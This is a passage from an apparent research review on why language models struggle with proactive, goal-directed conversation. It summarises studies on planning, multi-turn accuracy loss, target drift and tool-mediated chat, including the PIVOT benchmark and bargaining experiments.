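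Knowing exactly when to stop asking would have made only a few more of the PIVOT chats succeed. In 14 of the 150 chats, the first abrupt message came when the model already had its answer but pressed on. If the model had returned to the topic instead, and written nothing else abrupt, all 14 chats would have succeeded, raising the three models' combined successes from 7 to at most 21, or from 5% to 14%. In the other 118 chats with an abrupt message, the first one came before the model had the answer. A trained detector could have caught most of those messages, but the model would still have had to think of something better to ask.

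## Is weak planning the cause?

One explanation for results like PIVOT's is that language models plan badly. In this view, a model can word almost any reply well but often chooses the wrong kind, because it doesn't account for how the user will respond or where the conversation will be in a few messages. The tattoo chat seems to fit this explanation, since the model's question about coffee was fluent but came before the conversation had led to it.

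This explanation makes two claims. The first is that models struggle with choosing their moves, not with wording them. The second is that they choose badly because they don't look ahead. If the first is right, a model should do better when someone else chooses its moves. If the second is right, it should choose better moves when it has to think about the goal before replying.

Deng and colleagues tried both in their 2023 comparison of three kinds of proactive dialogue. They used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and Vicuna, a small open model. Neither had a thinking mode and both are long out of date, so their scores don't show how current models perform. The design is still useful because few later studies separate the choice of a move from its wording so directly.

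### ChatGPT in 2023

The clarification test used ambiguous questions about short stories and companies' financial reports. With ordinary instructions, raters gave both models a helpfulness score of zero, even when the prompt included an example of a good clarifying question. The models guessed what the user meant and answered, as ChatGPT did with Santa's reindeer.

In target-guided dialogue, ChatGPT brought up the target too soon. It mentioned the target in about 96% of its chats with a simulated user (a language model playing the human side), but usually within two or three turns, and human raters found the chats poorly connected. On a scale from 0 to 2, they rated coherence at 0.97 when the target was easy to reach and 0.84 when it was hard. An older system built for the task scored 1.42 and 1.21, although it reached fewer than half of its targets.

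In one item, a user says they love dogs, and the reply has to move the conversation towards listening to the piano. ChatGPT agreed that dogs are amazing companions, then asked whether the user had ever tried listening to music while playing the piano. A person replying to the same item said that their dogs fall asleep to music. Two years later, PIVOT similarly produced high acquisition rates and abrupt messages.

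In the bargaining test, ChatGPT played the seller, writing one reply at a time to continue human conversations collected by He and colleagues. It often accepted an offer where the human seller had held out for more, and it tended to name a price where the human had only said hello. When it had to predict what type of move the human seller would make next, it scored at most 58, where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. The best systems trained on such conversations scored about 86. Deng and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT compromised too readily instead of pursuing the best deal for itself.

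### Writing an analysis before the reply

Their remedy, called proactive chain-of-thought prompting, adds a step to their simpler proactive prompt. Before choosing an act a and writing the reply r, the model writes an analysis t of how far the conversation has got and what the goal requires next:

p(t, a, r | D, C, A),

with the background D, the conversation C and the list of acts A as before. In the researchers' example for bargaining, the analysis notes that the buyer's price is unacceptably low and that the seller should firmly raise it. The model then picks a type of move, such as a counteroffer, and words it.

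With the analysis and one worked example, ChatGPT's helpfulness score on the ambiguous questions rose from zero to 45.9 for the stories and 35.8 for the financial reports. In the reindeer chat, it pointed out that the text contained several reasons and asked which one the user meant. The best systems trained for the task scored higher, with 56.0 for the stories and 80.1 for the financial reports.

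The details don't fit the planning explanation very well, though. On the stories, ChatGPT was slightly better than the best trained system at recognizing which questions were ambiguous (an F1 of 27.9 against 23.6), but its clarifying questions were less helpful. Deng and colleagues also sorted 100 of its failures on the stories, and classed 48 as cases where the model correctly recognized that it should ask but failed to produce a clarifying question in the required form.

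The analysis also made target-guided chats more coherent, raising scores from 0.97 to 1.20 for easy targets and from 0.84 to 1.14 for hard ones, with almost no loss of success. But the model could still rush to the target after writing a plan. In one chat, the hidden target was "Gaullist", a follower of Charles de Gaulle, and the simulated user said they didn't enjoy wine but did enjoy psychology journals. After its analysis, ChatGPT immediately asked whether the user had read any Gaullist political philosophy, which counted as a success in two turns.

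### What happened when ChatGPT received a better strategy

The strongest evidence for the planning explanation comes from the bargaining test. In one condition, Deng and colleagues told ChatGPT which type of move and which negotiation strategies the human seller had used at that point, and left it to write the reply. They measured how firmly each reply held out for a good price with the sale-to-list ratio:

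ratio = (seller's current price − buyer's target) / (listed price − buyer's target).

A ratio of 1 means the seller is still asking the listed price, and 0 means the seller has come down to the buyer's target. For the television listed at $275, the buyer's target was $192, a gap of $83. When the seller asked for $245, the ratio was (245 − 192) / 83, or about 0.64.

| What ChatGPT received | Average ratio | Equivalent price for the television | Persuasive (0 to 2) | Natural (0 to 2) |
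|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0.48 | $232 | 1.24 | 1.94 |
| A list of possible moves | 0.43 | $228 | 1.28 | 1.82 |
| The list, plus instructions to write an analysis | 0.54 | $237 | 1.43 | 1.89 |
| The human seller's strategy | 0.64 | $245 | 1.54 | 1.97 |

With the human's strategy, the same model asked for the equivalent of $13 more. Its replies already sounded natural, so better wording can't explain much of the difference. The analysis closed just over a third of the gap, but the list of moves alone seems to have made ChatGPT more willing to concede.

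However, the ratio comes from single replies in 100 sampled conversations, not from finished deals. A seller who asks for more may get it or may lose the buyer, and the test did not run long enough to show which. One chat about a computer table and chair shows the problem. The seller wanted $50 and had already offered to take $40 with delivery included. The buyer, who could collect the table, offered $32. With ordinary instructions, ChatGPT suggested meeting halfway at $45, which was more than the seller had just asked for. With the analysis, it asked for $38, and the human seller proposed $35 to close the deal. The $45 reply scores highest on the ratio, although it is the least sensible of the three.

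The raters' preferences are better evidence. When Deng and colleagues asked them which system they would rather have selling for them, they chose the one with the human's strategy in 42% of comparisons and the one with ordinary instructions in 19%. So ChatGPT's main weakness in bargaining in 2023 was probably choosing which move to make.

It's less clear that a failure to look ahead caused this. ChatGPT favoured hedged and grateful phrases, and its training had rewarded replies that people liked. A model could predict that a concession would lose it money and still concede because its training had made it agreeable. If so, writing an analysis might help by reminding the model which side it represents, without improving its foresight.

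### Making a plan and carrying it out

Deng and colleagues supplied the human's strategy one reply at a time, so their test couldn't show whether a model would follow a plan through a whole conversation. *ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) scored planning separately from following the plan. It tested 22 models in 328 invented settings, which ranged from recommending a product to helping someone stuck on a computer task.

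To test planning, Liu and colleagues had the model read a setting and write a goal and a few steps towards it. GPT-4o then scored the plan from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference plan. In one setting, the user is a graphic designer in Hangzhou who loves experimental electronic music, and the assistant knows of a virtual-reality concert. The reference plan was to ask about the user's interest in music technology, describe the concert, point out how it combined visuals and music, and suggest going to something similar.

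To test how well the model could guide a user, the researchers gave it a goal and steps for reaching it, then had it start a conversation with a simulated user played by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also scored each finished chat from 1 to 10, based partly on whether the model had led the user step by step and sounded natural. Each setting had a version with a very agreeable user, a moderately agreeable one and a resistant one.

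Six of the models could run with thinking mode on or off:

| Model | Planning, off | Planning, on | Guidance, off | Guidance, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.05 | 6.51 | 8.50 | 8.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.91 | 6.70 | 8.61 | 8.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.67 | 6.98 | 8.61 | 8.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.43 | 6.81 | 8.55 | 8.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 6.25 | 6.52 | 8.34 | 8.43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.39 | 7.40 | 9.01 | 8.95 |

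Thinking raised all six planning scores, although Claude's hardly moved, and lowered five of the six guidance scores. If thinking made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all six planning scores would rise about 1.6% of the time, and at least five guidance scores would fall about 11% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest, because four of the models belong to one family. The drops in guidance are also small. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 8.50 to 8.38, which is less than the standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.21 that Liu and colleagues reported for guidance when they repeated the test on two other models. Thinking seems to have helped most of these models make plans, but it didn't measurably help them carry one out.

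The gap between planning and guidance was much wider in two models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model. They scored about a point higher on planning than ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size, but 0.74 points lower on guidance.

The chats suggest why. With thinking on, the Qwen models packed more steps of the plan into each message, especially the first, as did DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek's ordinary model. Some thinking models left labels such as "sub-target 1" in their messages or wrote several turns at once without waiting for the user. Claude and Gemini introduced the steps gradually whether thinking was on or off. A model that announces its whole plan in the opening message has certainly thought about the goal, but it doesn't let the user reply between steps, and in PIVOT that would make it sound abrupt. Some thinking models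 did better with the most resistant users, though, and gave them longer, more personal advice.

*ProactiveEval* could hide a benefit of planning, mainly because the models received the plan before the guidance test, which left less for thinking to improve. When Liu and colleagues withheld the goal in a smaller test, guidance scores fell from 8.15 to 6.05 for a small Qwen model and from 8.92 to 7.98 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With thinking mode on, Claude's score still fell, from 8.98 to 7.93. Scores were bound to fall somewhat if the judge still measured progress towards a goal the model had never seen, but the small model's larger drop suggests that weaker models depend more on being given a plan.

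The chats were also short, with at most six turns, and the model could see only the three most recent ones. Partway through a four-step plan, it might not have been able to tell which steps it had completed. The guidance scores also had little room to improve, since all but three of the 28 lay between 8 and about 9. GPT-4o wrote the settings, played the user and judged the result, so any bias it had could have affected all three. Its scores did agree well with the researchers' on a sample of 50 plans and chats, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.83 for planning and 0.72 for guidance.

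A model can write a good plan before a chat and still reason poorly during it. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) found that models did substantially worse on the same reasoning tasks inside a conversation than outside one, and also wrote shorter answers there. A planning score measured outside a chat may therefore overstate how well a model plans during one.

Models that operate software show the same gap between plan and execution. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), models that used websites on someone's behalf completed only 38.5% of the plans people had written for them. In the bargaining result, by contrast, ChatGPT improved once it had a person's strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), agents announced a type of plan and then kept to its structure in only 22% to 45% of runs on three sets of tasks. These figures are weak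 evidence about chat, since clicking the wrong link is very different from asking a question too early, but they do show that a model can have a good plan and still fail.

### Does thinking help newer models in conversation?

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues still considered it an open question whether longer reasoning would help in tasks that take many turns. It does help in conversations that consist mainly of asking good questions. In *Don't Wait to Reply*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had models question a simulated patient and then make a diagnosis. Reasoning before each message raised the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B from 35.5% to 46.7% and reduced the number of turns it needed from nearly ten to about seven. A larger Qwen3.5 model improved from 30.3% to 48.1%. Both also got better at Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies a secret object by asking yes-or-no questions.

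These results show that thinking can help in dialogue. *ProactiveEval* supplied the plan, whereas here the model had to decide what to ask next, which is where planning should matter. But patients expect doctors to ask questions, and nobody scored whether the model's questions sounded abrupt. Thinking could make a model much better at choosing what to ask without making it any better at raising the question naturally in a chat about fishing.

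Bargaining has improved as well. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash as buyers, using items from the same collection as Deng and colleagues but scoring finished deals. A deal scores 0 when the price is halfway between the two sides' targets and 1 when it equals the buyer's target. Thinking raised Qwen's average from 0.40 to 0.51 and DeepSeek's from 0.16 to 0.38, and the tool format that raised their success rates raised these averages further. If the television's seller was aiming for the full listed price, the gains from thinking would save the buyer about $5 with Qwen and $9 with DeepSeek. Qwen still rarely reached its target price, doing so in 13% of chats, up from 12%.

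Thinking often helps, but perhaps not by making models look further ahead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play a board game in which the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. For the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, they listed every move and countermove the model considered, then tested which parts of this reasoning best predicted the move it made.

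Models won more often when they compared more options for their next move. Once the researchers accounted for that, looking further ahead made no detectable difference. On average, the models looked between one and three and a half moves ahead, while earlier research had estimated four to six for people. The researchers predicted a model's choice best when they ignored everything after its own next move, even if the model had written out the opponent's replies. Deleting parts of the reasoning also showed that the choice depended mostly on what the model had written about its next move.

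Unlike a board game, a chat has no fixed rules or list of legal moves. If models reason about conversation the way they reason about board games, though, thinking would help them replace a clumsy question with a better one but wouldn't help them prepare a good question three messages in advance.

A negotiation experiment provides some evidence that they do. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour and warranty. Each side had private priorities. A good negotiator gives way on terms that matter more to the other side and asks for something valuable in return. In some trials, one or both sides received a ranked summary of what the other wanted.

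The models understood this information. Halfway through the negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's priorities was correct. But when only the seller had the information, the buyer benefited. On a scale where 0 is the worst acceptable deal and 1 is ideal, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The sellers used what they knew to accommodate the buyer and often got nothing in return. The final price also depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

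The researchers then tried a remedy similar to Deng and colleagues'. Before each offer, both sides had to state what they would give up, what they wanted in return and the package they proposed. This made single offers look more strategic but didn't bring the deals closer to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing. Among informed pairs, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, although with 100 trials in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. Cosentino and colleagues concluded that the models could state a sensible trade but couldn't fit one trade to the next over several turns.

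This is the best later test of the idea that a written plan fixes bad moves, and it counts against the idea, though the evidence is limited. Both sides had to use the template, so any bargaining advantage would have cancelled out, although more efficient deals would still have shown up. The models also reasoned before every offer anyway, so the template added less than the written analysis had added for ChatGPT. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, on which the researchers repeated the experiments, both date from 2025.

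Other studies suggest that stronger models bargain better but can still be short-sighted. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models captured more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) found that leading models selling to several buyers focused on the bids they already had instead of finding out what other buyers would pay. Some engineers don't let the language model decide prices. The freight negotiator in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) sets every price by fixed rules and uses the language model, at most, to write the message, an approach its designers credit to He and colleagues.

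### Predicting the user

Looking ahead in a chat also means predicting what the user will write, which is hard for reasons that have little to do with strategy. Wang and colleagues had models guess the user's likely replies while the user was still typing and prepare answers to them. The models responded faster at about the same accuracy. The time saved was greatest in Twenty Questions, where the reply is usually yes or no, and smaller with patients, whose answers vary more. A casual chat about fishing would presumably be even harder to predict.

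Larger models aren't reliably better at writing real user reactions. On difficult science questions, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) wrote a real reaction 13.1% of the time when it chose its most likely wording, while the largest model in the family, with 397 billion, did so 0.5% of the time. Training may help more than size, because a small Qwen model wrote more real reactions after the researchers trained it to make whole conversations go well, even though nobody had trained it to write the user's side.

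Thinking improves some kinds of prediction more than others. *PerSo* (2026) tests how well models understand people in persuasive conversations. Thinking raised the largest Qwen3.5 model's accuracy at recognizing emotions from 41% to 49%, but slightly lowered accuracy at recognizing intentions in all three model sizes. A model in PIVOT needs something like both skills, since it has to notice when a user is getting irritated and guess which question would lead them towards earphones.

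### How many of PIVOT's failures would better planning prevent?

Nobody has tested PIVOT by giving a model somebody else's moves, as Deng and colleagues did in bargaining, but the kinds of error offer some indirect evidence. In 68 of the 132 failed chats, the first abrupt message either raised the hidden question without any lead-in or relied on a strained link. Better preparation seems most likely to prevent failures of this kind. In the other 64, the model had already found a natural way to approach the question, or had the answer, and then didn't go back to the topic. A good plan would include going back, but checking what the user had just written would also lead the model to do so.

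Human performance also counts against the planning explanation. People can think several messages ahead, yet they did no better than GPT-4o in PIVOT, perhaps because eight short messages are too few for a plan to help.

Most of the successful chats that Sato and colleagues examined didn't need much planning, because the system asked its decisive question without preparation. It mostly needed a good question for that moment, and comparing more options for the next message might be enough to find one. Comparing options was also the part of thinking that seemed to help in the board game.

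## Do models lose the thread as a conversation goes on?

Models may score low on PIVOT because they lose track of their goal after a few messages, rather than because they plan badly. The best-known evidence for this comes from tasks where the goal is the user's.

### One instruction in several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models usually do well and spread each instruction over several messages. In one school mathematics problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the remaining facts one per message, and may mention the melting last. The model isn't told that more facts are coming.

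Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably say three. The mistake itself carries no penalty, because the chat continues until the model gets the right answer or the user has no more facts to reveal. The 2026 conference version of the paper notes that this chance to try again gives the model an advantage it lacks in the ordinary version of the task, which allows only one attempt.

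The researchers tested 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. They describe the result as a fall from about 90% to 65%. They also report that models lost 39% of their score on average across all six tasks, evidently using a different method of averaging. The rewording did not cause the drop, since models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list.

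Each model attempted each instruction ten times, so the researchers could separate two ways of doing badly. They define a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores on an instruction, which is roughly how well it does in its best runs. Its unreliability is the gap between good runs and bad ones:

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Suppose two models both average 60 out of 100. One scores 60 every time, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The other scores 100 in six runs and 0 in four, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. Splitting the instructions lowered models' aptitude by 16% on average, but it more than doubled their unreliability, with a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction typically 50 points apart. Turning the models' randomness setting to zero didn't solve the problem.

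This measure of aptitude gives a model full marks for a problem it solves in only two runs out of ten, so the result shows that the models could still do most of the tasks some of the time.

### Wrong guesses or forgotten facts?

Laban and colleagues traced many failures to early guesses. The models proposed complete answers before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those answers when new facts arrived. A model that has already answered "three hours" may adjust that figure when the user mentions the melting, instead of recalculating. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies whose assumptions they could later confuse with the user's requirements. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for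 assumptions.

If the models simply forgot facts, reminding them should help. The researchers tried two kinds of reminder on four of the tasks. GPT-4o's average scores were:

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| In one message | 93.0 |
| In one message, as a bulleted list | 90.9 |
| Split over several messages | 59.1 |
| Split, with each message repeating all the earlier pieces | 65.3 |
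| Split, with a final message repeating every piece | 76.6 |

The final reminder recovered about half of the loss. Although that last message contained everything the model needed, GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the bulleted list with no conversation before it. Forgetting can't explain that difference. Something in the earlier conversation must have lowered the score, probably the model's own wrong answers.

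The length of the conversation mattered surprisingly little. The researchers split 31 instructions into from two to eight pieces, and both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable with just two. Further splitting made little difference. If models gradually lost the thread, we would expect their reliability to keep falling as the number of pieces grew.

A system with a hidden objective is given its whole goal before the chat starts, but it still has to guess where the conversation is going, and it could build on a wrong guess in the same way. The model that brought up morning coffee in the tattoo chat may have been sticking to a plan it had already made, although one chat isn't enough to establish that.

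### Newer models

Models released since then still lose accuracy over a conversation, but less than earlier ones did. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had tested newer models and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a much larger drop. They used four of the original tasks and put the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 still fell from over 90% to 48.5%, slightly below the 53.6% that the much older GPT-4o mini scored with split instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking mode on, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

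The most recent comparison, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), used all six tasks and scored only the final reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instructions lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.193, Grok 4.5's by 0.164 and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.137. Luna's drop was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. Neither Grok 4.5 nor Luna is among the strongest models of December 2026, so the best current models' scores may drop less.

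Other kinds of conversation show similar losses. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model could look up documents. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Most models' scores fell mainly at the first follow-up and then stayed roughly level, though Opus's recovered a little. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because the LLM judge wasn't shown what the model had looked up for earlier requests and may have marked it down for reusing that information.

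Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own replies caused the drop in scores. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same, and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose by 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss from splitting. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made no difference, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the text.

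The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly offset each other. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Removing them helped most when the model had to write commands for other software and hurt when it had to write a program, probably because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work.

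The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of this was probably luck, since each conversation got about six chances to improve. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. A model's earlier replies affect its later ones, but they seem to explain only part of the loss.

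Better memory doesn't help much either. Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a system that stored facts from the conversation and retrieved them when they seemed relevant, but its score rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. When a second model rewrote the whole conversation as one complete request, the score rose to 73.9%. The facts were already in the conversation, but the model did much better when they were put together for it.

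They argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can solve this problem, because users leave out information that no model could recover. Some information is missing halfway through these chats, but the user has revealed all of it by the end. The argument also conflicts with the results of Chen, Wu and Leskovec, who regained most of the lost performance on mathematics by training small models to wait for the last piece. They conclude that models can largely close the gap by learning from their own answers to complete instructions, although their tests had only about 100 instructions per task.

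### A target that nobody wrote down

In all of these tests, the goal is somewhere in the text. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the goal is absent from the text. The work was first presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on giving models stable personalities.

Researchers show a model ten numbers and tell it to choose one secretly. A second model tries to identify the number by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy which number it chose. The original conversation continues without that question, so the model never sees its earlier replies to it. The drift rate is the number of times the reported choice changes, divided by the number of turns. A second version uses ten things, such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower, instead of numbers.

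| Model | Drift, numbers | Drift, things |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71% | 33% |

Drift ranged from 17% to 100% with numbers and from 11% to 38% with things. Nearly every game contained at least one change. Reasoning had no consistent effect. In the number game, it made DeepSeek contradict itself less often but change its reported number more often.

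The model probably never had a number in any lasting sense, although "drift" suggests that it had one and lost it. The model works from the text it receives each time. If it is told to choose secretly and replies only "yes" or "no", its choice doesn't appear in that text. When the researchers ask for the number, the model has to come up with one that fits the answers so far, and a slightly longer conversation can lead to a different number. Private reasoning would help if the model wrote its choice there and could read it later, but chat software often discards the reasoning after each reply.

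Some of the figures probably also reflect how the researchers asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number every time, whereas a model choosing at random from the ten numbers would sometimes repeat itself. Claude changed its answer only 12% of the time when it chose things instead of numbers, so the 100% rate looks like a quirk of how it responded to the number question. The samples were also small, and all the models are now old.

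A hidden objective in a system prompt is different, because a PIVOT model can read it again at every message. Luo and colleagues found that targets shifted unless the selected target was in the text. The errors in PIVOT also suggest that the models hadn't forgotten the goal, since they usually got the answer and sometimes kept pursuing it afterwards.

A PIVOT model could still lose whatever it hasn't written down. It might plan to move from boredom to music and then to earphones, but the user sees only a question about music. Unless the software keeps the model's reasoning, the model has to infer the question's purpose when it generates its next message. The same applies to an unstated judgement that the user has already answered a question.

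Training can make unwritten targets steadier. Luo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a penalty that grew as its probabilities for the ten numbers moved further from the ones it first gave. Its drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but the target still changed at least once in 95% of games. Developers who control the software can get better results more easily by writing the target down.

### Training that rewards the next reply

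Another possible cause is training that scores each reply on its own, which could make a model passive. *CollabLLM* distinguishes this from training that scores the whole conversation.

Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. Raters give a correct answer 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and a question about what the user meant 0.3, because it doesn't answer the request. Guessing averages 0.5, so training on single replies will teach the model to guess. If the raters instead scored the conversation two messages later, asking would score higher, because the model would almost always answer correctly once the user had clarified. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever a reply lowers the immediate score but helps later in the conversation.

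Liu, Zhu and colleagues regard early guessing as a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasive replies. On this view, the model says that Jay needs three hours because guessing usually earned a good score in training, not because it is confused.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked important information. Seven models, ranging from small open ones to leading commercial ones, asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better. The researchers attribute this to training on single exchanges and rewards for direct answers.

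They then trained a Qwen model with a reward that counted both what a question revealed immediately and how much it improved the rest of the conversation. The trained model obtained missing information on more than 88% of deliberately vague requests, without asking needless questions about complete ones. This shows that a different reward can make a model ask, but it doesn't prove that the usual reward made models passive, because the text models first trained on may also have taught them to answer directly. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on scores for single replies and the other on the outcome of whole conversations.

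Telling models to ask questions may not be enough when the answers only become useful later. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks for a simulated user who didn't volunteer their preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agents could ask about these preferences while they worked. Later, they had to act for the user without being able to ask, for example by answering an invitation to a crowded event.

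The eight models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Giving them the relevant preference raised their accuracy on the later tasks by 62 to 77 points. A large difference was inevitable because the researchers had chosen tasks that an agent would normally get wrong without the preference. The more informative result is that various instructions to ask questions recovered at most 15.5% of the difference. However, the agents had to work out which of many possible questions would matter later, whereas PIVOT supplies the question.

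Passivity therefore explains what models do without a hidden objective better than what they do with one. In the customer service study by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, the models usually got the preset information when instructed to seek it, and never got it without that instruction. The PIVOT models were, if anything, too persistent. Training on single replies could still explain some of their clumsiness. A remark that prepares for a question two messages later earns no reward by itself, so training on single replies would do little to teach a model to make one.

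### Holding the conversation through a tool

If ordinary chat encourages a model to treat each reply as a separate job, presenting the conversation differently might help. Many models now get extensive training as agents, which search the web, run programs and use other software over many steps to finish a task. Chen, Lin and colleagues tested whether models could use those skills in conversation. Their method, called tool-mediated interaction, requires no further training.

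In ordinary chat, the model writes a message, its turn ends, and the other party's answer comes back as a user message. In the new format, the model has a tool called "interact":

1. The model reasons about the situation and calls the tool with the message it wants to send.
2. The software passes the message to the other party, who sees only the message and not the reasoning.
3. The other party's answer comes back to the model as the tool's result, in the same form as the result of a web search.
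4. The model reads the result along with all its earlier reasoning, and decides what to do next.

This continues until the conversation ends. As far as the format is concerned, the model is carrying out one long task the whole time. The two formats also differ in what the software adds to the text after each exchange:

ordinary chat: the model's message + the user message

tool format: the model's reasoning + the tool call + the tool result

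The researchers compared the formats on four tasks with simulated partners. In the first, the model pursued a private social goal, such as persuading someone to come on a weekend trip. In the others, it gave emotional support, tried to persuade someone to donate part of a $2 payment to charity, or bargained as a buyer. As described earlier, a buyer's margin of 1 corresponds to the buyer's target price. The main comparison covered 15,678 conversations, and a further test covered 2,613 more in which Qwen kept its reasoning in ordinary chat.

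| Task and model | Chat, no thinking | Chat, thinking | Chat, reasoning kept | Tool format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social goal (0 to 10), Qwen3.8-Flash | 7.92 | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Social goal, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 8.02 | 8.09 | not tested | 8.41 |
| Emotional support (0 to 4), Qwen | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Emotional support, DeepSeek | 1.50 | 1.72 | not tested | 1.92 |
| Donation, Qwen | $0.63 | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
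| Donation, DeepSeek | $0.66 | $0.67 | not tested | $0.69 |
| Buyer's margin, Qwen | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Buyer's margin, DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.38 | not tested | 0.51 |

The tool format scored highest in all eight comparisons. The improvement was largest in bargaining, where Qwen's margin rose from 0.51 to 0.73. DeepSeek's extra two cents in donations could easily be due to chance, since its average varied by about that much between repeats.

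To test whether the models did better because they could read their earlier reasoning, Chen and colleagues kept Qwen's reasoning in an ordinary chat. (They couldn't test DeepSeek this way because it keeps its earlier reasoning only when it uses tools.) Keeping the reasoning raised Qwen's bargaining margin from 0.51 to 0.57, about a quarter of the improvement from the tool format. On the other three tasks, its scores were slightly lower than with ordinary thinking. So losing the unwritten plan between messages seems to be a small part of the problem, at least for Qwen on these tasks.

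With the tool format, the models wrote 42% to 82% less reasoning per message than in ordinary chat with thinking, so longer thinking doesn't explain why the format worked, either. They also repeated less of what they had already written.

Their behavior changed. As buyers, they opened with offers that were lower by almost 4% of the listed price. They then conceded more while bargaining, but their final price was still lower by about 2% of the listed price. In the weekend trip scenario, Qwen responded to a refusal by asking about the other person's existing plans in 9 of 15 conversations, compared with 2 of 15 in ordinary chat with thinking. The other person never accepted the original invitation, but Qwen more often made concrete plans with them for a later trip.

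The emotional support conversations are the closest to PIVOT, because the model had to draw information out of someone. Across three scenarios, models using the tool format asked a specific question that produced new information in 13 of 18 conversations, compared with 2 of 18 with ordinary thinking. They used that information to offer concrete help in their next reply in 7 of the 18, and never did so with ordinary thinking. In one conversation, DeepSeek learned that a job seeker had no experience in graphic design and suggested ways to build a portfolio. However, the researchers picked these scenarios, and the weekend trip, because the tool format had helped most there, so its usual effect is smaller than these counts show.

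The models also ended more conversations themselves in the social tasks. Qwen's share rose from 52% to 78%, and DeepSeek's from 42% to 74%. Many PIVOT chats might have gone better if the model had recognized that it had finished, though it would then have had to go back to talking about fishing instead of ending the conversation.

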